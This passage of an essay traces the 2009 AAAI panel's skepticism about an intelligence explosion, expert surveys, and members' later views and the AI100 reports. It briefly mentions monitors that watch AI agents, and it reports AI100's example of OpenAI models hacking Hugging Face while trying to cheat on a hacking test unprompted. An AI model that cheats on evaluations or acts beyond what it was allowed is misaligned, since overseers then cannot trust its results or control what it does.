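A more serious problem is that long-range forecasters get little feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained and can adjust, but an AI researcher who predicts what will happen in 50 years may never find out. The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong asked whether anything of value could be extracted from the varied predictions about AI, and thought the question mattered because some of those predictions were of extreme danger.

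The early record of AI forecasting is not encouraging. Open Philanthropy recounts that in the late 1950s the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took about 40 years. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. The panel's members knew this history of failed predictions, which probably made them wary of making new ones.

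Experts have also been too doubtful. Russell and colleagues mentioned Rutherford and also Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. A spacecraft flew past Venus six years later, though no person has yet traveled to another planet. These cases are a reason for less confidence in both hopeful and doubtful predictions, but they don't show which way experts usually err.

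### Twenty-five opinions or one?

Agreement among experts is most convincing when they reach their views separately. An observer might think that an intelligence explosion is as likely as not, and that any given researcher would have an 80 percent chance of expressing doubt if no explosion were coming and a 60 percent chance if one were. One researcher's doubt should then move the observer's odds against an explosion from even to 4 to 3, a probability of about 57 percent.

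If 25 researchers formed their views independently and all expressed doubt, the odds would be (4/3)^25, or about 1,300 to 1. But if they all based their doubt on the same observation, such as AI's slow progress, their 25 opinions would count as no more than one, and the odds would still be 4 to 3.

The panel members' judgments were only partly independent. They came from several branches of AI and had different experiences of what worked, but they had all experienced slow progress and had discussed the question together for months. Without each member's reasons, readers cannot tell how much independent evidence was behind the "overall skepticism".

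A survey at least shows how opinions are distributed, though it cannot guarantee independence either. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports what AI experts thought of the argument for an intelligence explosion.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% ("quite likely") | 12% |
| 61–80% ("likely") | 17% |
| 41–60% ("about even") | 21% |
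| 21–40% ("unlikely") | 24% |
| 0–20% ("quite unlikely") | 26% |

Half of these experts considered the argument unlikely to be correct, and the lowest band was the most common answer. A chair summarizing the results in two words might well have chosen "overall skepticism". But 29 percent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct. If each answer counts as the midpoint of its band, the average is about 43 percent, which few people would call low.

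The survey cannot show what the panel's members thought in 2009, because its respondents were different people answering years later. The respondents were also judging what would happen if AI systems did nearly all research and development, but a panelist might have doubted an intelligence explosion because that condition seemed so far off.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that answers about the intelligence explosion argument were "remarkably stable" across three surveys since 2016. Each time, the median respondent put the chance that the argument was broadly correct at 41 to 60 percent. In the latest survey, the median respondent also gave AI a 10 percent chance of becoming vastly better than people within two years of reaching human level, and a 60 percent chance within 30 years.

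AAAI used both a panel and a survey in a later study. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, AAAI's 2025 presidential panel had 24 researchers, about as many as the 2009 panel, and added a survey of 475 people. About two-thirds of the respondents came from universities, so the survey probably reflects academic opinion better than opinion in the companies building the largest systems, though readers can see that limitation and allow for it.

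### What unpublished reasons cost

When experts give their reasons, readers can also notice when an opinion has gone out of date, as the members' remark that no existing project could lead to self-improving systems has. A reader who had only the words "overall skepticism" could not tell whether the outdated remark should change the panel's conclusion or whether the members had other reasons that still held.

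The panel's critics had the same problem. Yampolskiy had no argument from the members to answer, so he classified their attitude. Hibbard argued that intelligent machines are possible, which the members already accepted. If the panel had published its reasoning, both critics could have attacked the weakest step or found that they agreed with more of it than they expected. The members could then have defended that step or changed their minds.

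A rationale would also have helped readers who fully trusted the panel decide how much to prepare. Russell and colleagues argued that even a small but non-negligible chance of building human-level AI justifies a modest investment in safety research, much as people insure their homes against fires they do not expect. Insurers can set a price because they know roughly how often houses burn. If a $300,000 house has a 1 in 300 chance of burning down each year, the average annual loss is $1,000. The panel's readers could not make a similar estimate because they knew only that its members thought the chance was low.

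## How the members and their field moved afterwards

Within about five years, both chairs were talking about the subject differently. Selman described what had changed "5 years later" in his slides on the intelligence explosion. The slides are undated, but he probably showed them in January 2015 at a Puerto Rico conference organized by the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies and hosts the file.

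### What changed for the chairs

Selman attributed the new mood among "a good fraction" of AI researchers mainly to better machine perception, and he thought progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. Researchers had designed earlier programs for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that information about the programs' surroundings would come from elsewhere. Selman said that even Stanley, the car with which Thrun's team won the 2005 desert race, drove around "blind".

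Suppose a household robot has to recognize an object, plan what to do with it and pick it up. If planning and grasping each succeed 90 percent of the time but recognition succeeds only 10 percent of the time, the robot finishes about 8 percent of its tasks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). If recognition improves to 90 percent, it finishes about 73 percent, with no improvement in planning or grasping. Many of the panel's members worked on reasoning, planning and multi-agent systems. They could have seen slow progress in their own subjects for years without knowing how much those subjects would gain from a breakthrough in another one.

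Selman still saw large gaps. He gave an example that he credited to Etzioni: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." People know at once that the table was made of Styrofoam, but a program needed common sense to work that out. Chatbots now handle such sentences routinely.

He reported that more researchers saw human-level AI approaching, but they did not agree on what to do about it. He thought they might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the technologies behind them would be much harder, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars also needed to act autonomously. He preferred safeguards, either provable limits on a system's behavior or separate AI modules that "watch" over it while it runs. Anthropic's monitor, which checks its agents' actions before they take them, is a safeguard of the second kind.

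Selman did not base "a good fraction" on a survey, and his audience was already interested in AI risk. But there is some evidence of interest elsewhere. In August 2013 the IJCAI conference, where the panel had given its one-hour briefing four years earlier, held a 90-minute discussion in Beijing called "What If We Succeed?" It was on a Friday afternoon, after the last contributed talks. Bryson (2013) reports in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* that the speakers wondered whether anybody would come, but that the hall was full.

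Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher and one of the speakers, remembered an argument about whether humanity ever faces threats to its existence. One of the optimists said that disasters had destroyed only particular groups of people, and she answered, "Groups are getting bigger." Stuart Russell, who chaired the session, wanted AI researchers to prepare as the scientists who opposed biological weapons had. Thrun, the only speaker who had been on the AAAI panel, was "extremely optimistic" and perhaps wanted people not to be afraid. The hall was full, which shows that AI researchers cared about the question, but attendance doesn't show which speakers they agreed with.

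In his 2016 slides, Horvitz made a quieter revision, replacing the "overall skepticism" of 2009 with "differences on concerns". He also listed research guidelines among the longer-term findings, although the interim report contains none, and wrote that the panel had seen "value in repeating exercise".

### A study meant to last a century

Horvitz proposed a hundred-year program because, according to AI100, the panel's questions had proved too large to settle in a single study. He took the idea to Stanford in early 2014 because he thought a university would be the most stable host, and Stanford accepted it that June. A standing committee with changing members chooses a new study panel every five years, and each panel spends about a year on a report. Later panels can therefore check what earlier ones said, which nobody was assigned to do after the 2009 panel.

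Horvitz's framing memo treats loss of control as an open question. Five years earlier, McAllester's group had wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. Horvitz asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about, and what research would help people understand them. He distinguished a fast route, through a "singularity", from a "slow, insidious course of refinement". He thought studies would be useful either way, because they could show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or find ways to make them less likely.

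In his 2014 memo, Horvitz was still concerned about the effects of fear. He asked whether anxiety about machines taking control might slow or shut down research that would help people, and wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". AAAI had started from much the same concern in 2008, but in 2014 Horvitz did not assume that the result would be reassurance.

The standing committee expected to have several years before its first report, but within months AI was getting so much public attention that the committee shortened the schedule. Four of its seven members had been on the AAAI panel: Grosz, who chaired the committee, Horvitz, Mackworth and Mitchell. So had five of the 17 people who wrote the 2016 report: Stone, who chaired the study panel, Etzioni, Kraus, Parkes and Tambe. Five of these nine contributors to the successor project are missing from the 2009 Asilomar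 photograph and probably missed that weekend.

The 2016 report's statement that AI was not an imminent threat to humankind only weakly confirms the AAAI panel's findings, partly because the two groups shared members. The standing committee had also asked a different question, which was how AI might affect daily life in a typical North American city over the next 15 years. Grosz and Stone explained that the authors deliberately gave little weight to positions they considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. Because the authors had mostly set these views aside in advance, they could hardly have tested them.

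They also wrote that each AI application "requires years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". That described the AI of 2016 well, but it no longer holds for a model that can write programs, translate and summarize medical papers without being built separately for each task.

The second report appeared in 2021, and Boutilier, another member of the 2009 panel, was one of its authors. Its main message was that people had to pay attention to everyday uses of AI and to how people were abusing it, according to Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils*. ChatGPT came out 14 months later. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the third study panel admitted its predecessors had not foreseen it, and warned readers that its own report would be out of date by the time they read it.

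That third report came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford led the study panel, and McIlraith, who had been on the AAAI panel, chaired the standing committee. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's 12 main points, including that AI risks once seen as "pure science fiction" are now emerging. Infobae gives the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as the report's example. The models were trying to cheat on a test of their hacking ability, and nobody had told them to hack the company.

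None of the 12 points forecasts an intelligence explosion, and several are about old concerns such as crime and weapons. But this is a large change from 2016, when the first study panel treated dangerous AI as a subject for the popular press, because the third panel had an actual case to describe.

Wooldridge also discussed why AI researchers had underestimated the gains from making their systems bigger. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) says his talk covered this failure of "the field's own insiders" and what it suggests about forecasting. His explanation would also matter for the 2009 panel, since most of its field had similarly underestimated neural networks.

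### Where individual members ended up

Andrew Ng remained unworried. In March 2015 he said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is a good one if AI would give as much warning as overcrowding on Mars, where settlers would arrive by rocket a few at a time and people would notice the crowding long before it became a crisis. It is less apt if AI software could improve explosively on chips that a laboratory already owns. By October 2023 Ng was telling the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI.

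Etzioni was nearly as skeptical, and in 2016 he argued in MIT Technology Review that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. In the same magazine in 2020, he more usefully proposed looking for "canaries", advances that would warn people that human-level AI was getting closer. His examples included self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that can formulate their own learning problems. Nobody on the 2009 panel had published anything like this. Naming canaries in advance makes clear what would change a skeptic's mind and lets other people check whether it has happened.

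McAllester moved toward the risk advocates on one point. In 2014 he wrote on his blog that nobody could really predict when human-level AI would arrive, and quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy's estimate of between five and five hundred years. Given that uncertainty, he thought it prudent to consider how to make AI friendly. He suggested a "servant mission", in which an AI system would fulfill a particular person's requests within the law. In 2009 and 2011 he had only looked forward to an AI chain reaction, so the 2014 post is the first clear sign that he thought somebody should prepare for one.

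Dietterich, then AAAI's president, wrote a column with Horvitz for Communications of the ACM in October 2015. They raised the problem of machines that take instructions too literally, such as a self-driving car that endangers pedestrians because it was told to drive "as quickly as possible". They also argued that a runaway intelligence explosion runs counter to what researchers know about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. This argument, published six years after the panel, is the closest that any members came to publishing the missing rationale.

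They argue that some problems get harder much faster than computers get better. For example, a program might plan by checking every possible sequence of moves, with two choices at each step. A 20-step plan has about a million possible sequences, and each extra step doubles the number, so a machine 1,000 times as fast could plan only about ten steps further ahead. If designing better AI is like this, each improvement will add less than the one before, and the process will slow down.

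This is a much better argument than the disappointing pace of research, but complexity results usually apply to the hardest cases or to exact solutions. People plan journeys and design aircraft without considering every possibility, and a machine could get better at finding good shortcuts. It also doesn't follow that machines would slow down anywhere near the human level. Dietterich and Horvitz themselves conceded that a system redesigning itself might still make significant jumps in ability.

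Horvitz went further in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which made ten recommendations about AI. The last was to "prioritize the scrutiny of potential catastrophic outcomes". Its examples were fast-spreading pathogens designed with AI and developments that lead to "inescapable dependencies or irrevocable losses of human control". Three of the four authors, Horvitz, McIlraith and Stone, had been on the AAAI panel. The four also wanted laws to stop companies from deploying powerful systems that do not meet standards of due diligence, and research into why AI abilities sometimes improve suddenly.

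Horvitz and colleagues did not say how likely any catastrophe was, so they did not contradict the "low likelihood" of 2009, but their advice was different. In 2009 McAllester's group wanted to turn public attention from radical outcomes to shorter-term problems, whereas Horvitz and colleagues considered both critically important. The change is most striking for Stone, who with Grosz had called general-purpose AI science fiction only six years earlier. By mentioning inescapable dependencies, Horvitz and colleagues also implied that people could lose control without an intelligence explosion.

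### Two meetings in 2017

In early 2017, Horvitz and the physicist Lawrence Krauss gathered some 40 scientists, computer-security experts and policy specialists at Arizona State University for a workshop called "Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes". Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped pay for it. The NZ Herald reported that a red team of attackers and a blue team of defenders worked through scenarios ranging from stock-market manipulation to global war. Krauss said that some of the project's more pessimistic backers had at first found Horvitz's outlook too positive.

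The AAAI panel had mostly asked whether a catastrophe was likely. The workshop's participants assumed that something had gone badly wrong and asked how it could have happened and what would have stopped it. This approach doesn't require people to agree about probabilities, and the panel's members had not agreed about them either. It also makes people describe a mechanism in enough detail for others to find mistakes in it, as the panelists had wanted. It cannot show that a scenario is likely, though, because a clever team can write plausible steps toward something that will never happen.

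People easily confuse the panel's meeting at Asilomar with the one the Future of Life Institute held there in January 2017. AAAI had gathered a small group of AI researchers, while the institute invited well over a hundred people, including economists, philosophers and prominent risk advocates. The 2017 meeting produced 23 principles that anybody could sign. Under one principle, people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities, because there is no consensus. Under another, systems designed to improve themselves recursively should be subject to strict safety and control measures.

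Signers of the 2017 principles had to treat an intelligence explosion as something to prepare for, but they did not have to believe it was likely, and the list gives no probability for one. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* claims that most of the principles now conflict with what AI developers do, although it also puts the number of principles kept at zero.

### Was the panel typical?

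The individual statements show that some members changed their emphasis and others did not. Surveys are better evidence of what AI researchers in general believed. The table gives each survey's main result about timing.

| Survey | Respondents | What they were predicting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 people at the AGI-09 conference | AI that passes the Turing test | Median: 50% chance by 2040 |
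| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors | AI that does most human jobs at least as well as a typical person | Median: 50% chance by 2050 |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 of 193 AAAI fellows | AI much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field | 67.5% said more than 25 years; 25% said never |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors at two leading AI conferences | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Combined forecast: 50% chance by 2060 |
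| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | The same | Combined forecast: 50% chance by 2047 |

The dates in the table do not show whether the panel was typical, because its members' estimates in 2009 ran from 20 to 1,000 years and every date falls within that range. Only the first survey took place that year, and its 21 respondents had chosen to attend a conference on human-level AI.

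Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey is more useful because it also covered what would happen after machines reached human level. Of the four groups they questioned, the 100 most-cited authors were most like the panel. The median respondent in that group gave a 5 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of reaching human level, and a 50 percent chance within 30 years. The panel therefore looks typical in doubting a sudden explosion, but these researchers were much less doubtful about a slower one.

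They were less comfortable about the consequences, giving on average an 8 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity and a 20 percent chance that it would turn out extremely well. If human-level AI arrives, that puts the chance of a "radical outcome", in Horvitz and Selman's sense, at about 28 percent, which is hard to call a "low likelihood". Only 29 of the 100 answered, however, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply.

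Etzioni polled AAAI fellows, the group most like the panel, since fellows are chosen for long and distinguished research careers and many panel members were fellows. None of the 80 respondents expected superintelligence within ten years, and only six expected it in 10 to 25 years. Etzioni combined the other 74 and concluded that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous, and that Bostrom's argument for worry had never depended on its coming soon. The objection is strong, because an AAAI fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and feared it would have counted as one of the 74. In the same poll, 60 of the 80 fellows thought superintelligence would arrive eventually. Etzioni's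 result therefore fits the panel's doubts about an early intelligence explosion, but it is not evidence that the panel was right to be comfortable.

The AI Impacts surveys are by far the largest, but their respondents answered seven to 14 years after the panel's meeting, and many would have been students or schoolchildren in 2009. The surveys are better evidence of how the field moved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the combined forecast for human-level AI came only one year closer between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then 13 years closer in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Opinions of the argument for an intelligence explosion, which concerns what would happen after human-level AI, hardly changed over the same period.

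Even these dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the organizers asked for the year in which human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance, the answer was 17 years away. When they named years and asked for the probability, the 50 percent point was 34 years away. Respondents also gave dates about 70 years later for automating every occupation than for automating every task, although the two should be nearly the same. Different readings of the question may also partly explain the AAAI panel's enormous range, because as far as is known, nobody told its members exactly what counted as human-level AI.

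In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI said the median view was about 10 percent. Globaia reports that the median rose from 5 to 10 percent between surveys in 2023 and 2024.

That increase is probably not real. The median is at least 10 percent if 51 percent of people give an answer that high, but lower if only 38 percent do, so one survey can produce both numbers, depending on which question somebody quotes. The "2024" survey is also very likely the one from October 2023, whose results first appeared the following January. Scher's figure is accurate for one wording and too high for others. Under any of the wordings, more than a third of these researchers saw a risk that most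 people would want somebody to work on, though 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

### AAAI's second panel

In 2024 AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, set up another presidential panel, on the future of AI research. It worked from that summer to the following spring, about as long as the first panel had, and finished its report. *Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025) has 17 chapters, on subjects that include AI agents, ethics and safety, and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each chapter has a "community opinion" section that draws on a survey of 475 people.

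Seven of the 24 other members of Rossi's panel had served on the 2008–2009 panel: Dietterich, Etzioni, Horvitz, Mackworth, Selman, Stone and Tambe. Unlike the earlier panel, Rossi's included a leading advocate of taking AI risk seriously, Stuart Russell. Readers of the AGI chapter therefore know that someone who believed the worrying arguments was able to object to how the panel described them.

In the survey's best-known result, about 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This claim is easier to test than the "overall skepticism" of 2009. It is also narrower, because it is about one method, and a respondent could still expect AGI within ten years by another. The third AI100 panel later credited scaling with nearly all of the previous five years' progress but thought it was running into limits, since good training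 data was becoming scarce and, as Infobae reports, the cost of training a leading model had risen from about $5 million to nearly $500 million.

In the new survey, 77 percent of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. But 70 percent opposed a halt to AGI research lasting until someone found a way to make AGI fully safe and controllable. The members of the first panel would probably have held similar views, since they wanted more research on verification and proposed no limits on AI research.

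In December 2025 the project's members began a series of recorded discussions about particular chapters, starting with AGI. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) lists the speakers as Horvitz, Russell and Holger Hoos, an AI researcher at RWTH Aachen University, with Rossi as moderator. Horvitz had reported the first panel's doubts on the subject sixteen years earlier, on behalf of 25 AI researchers, and Russell was among those who had argued hardest that those doubts were not a reason to relax.
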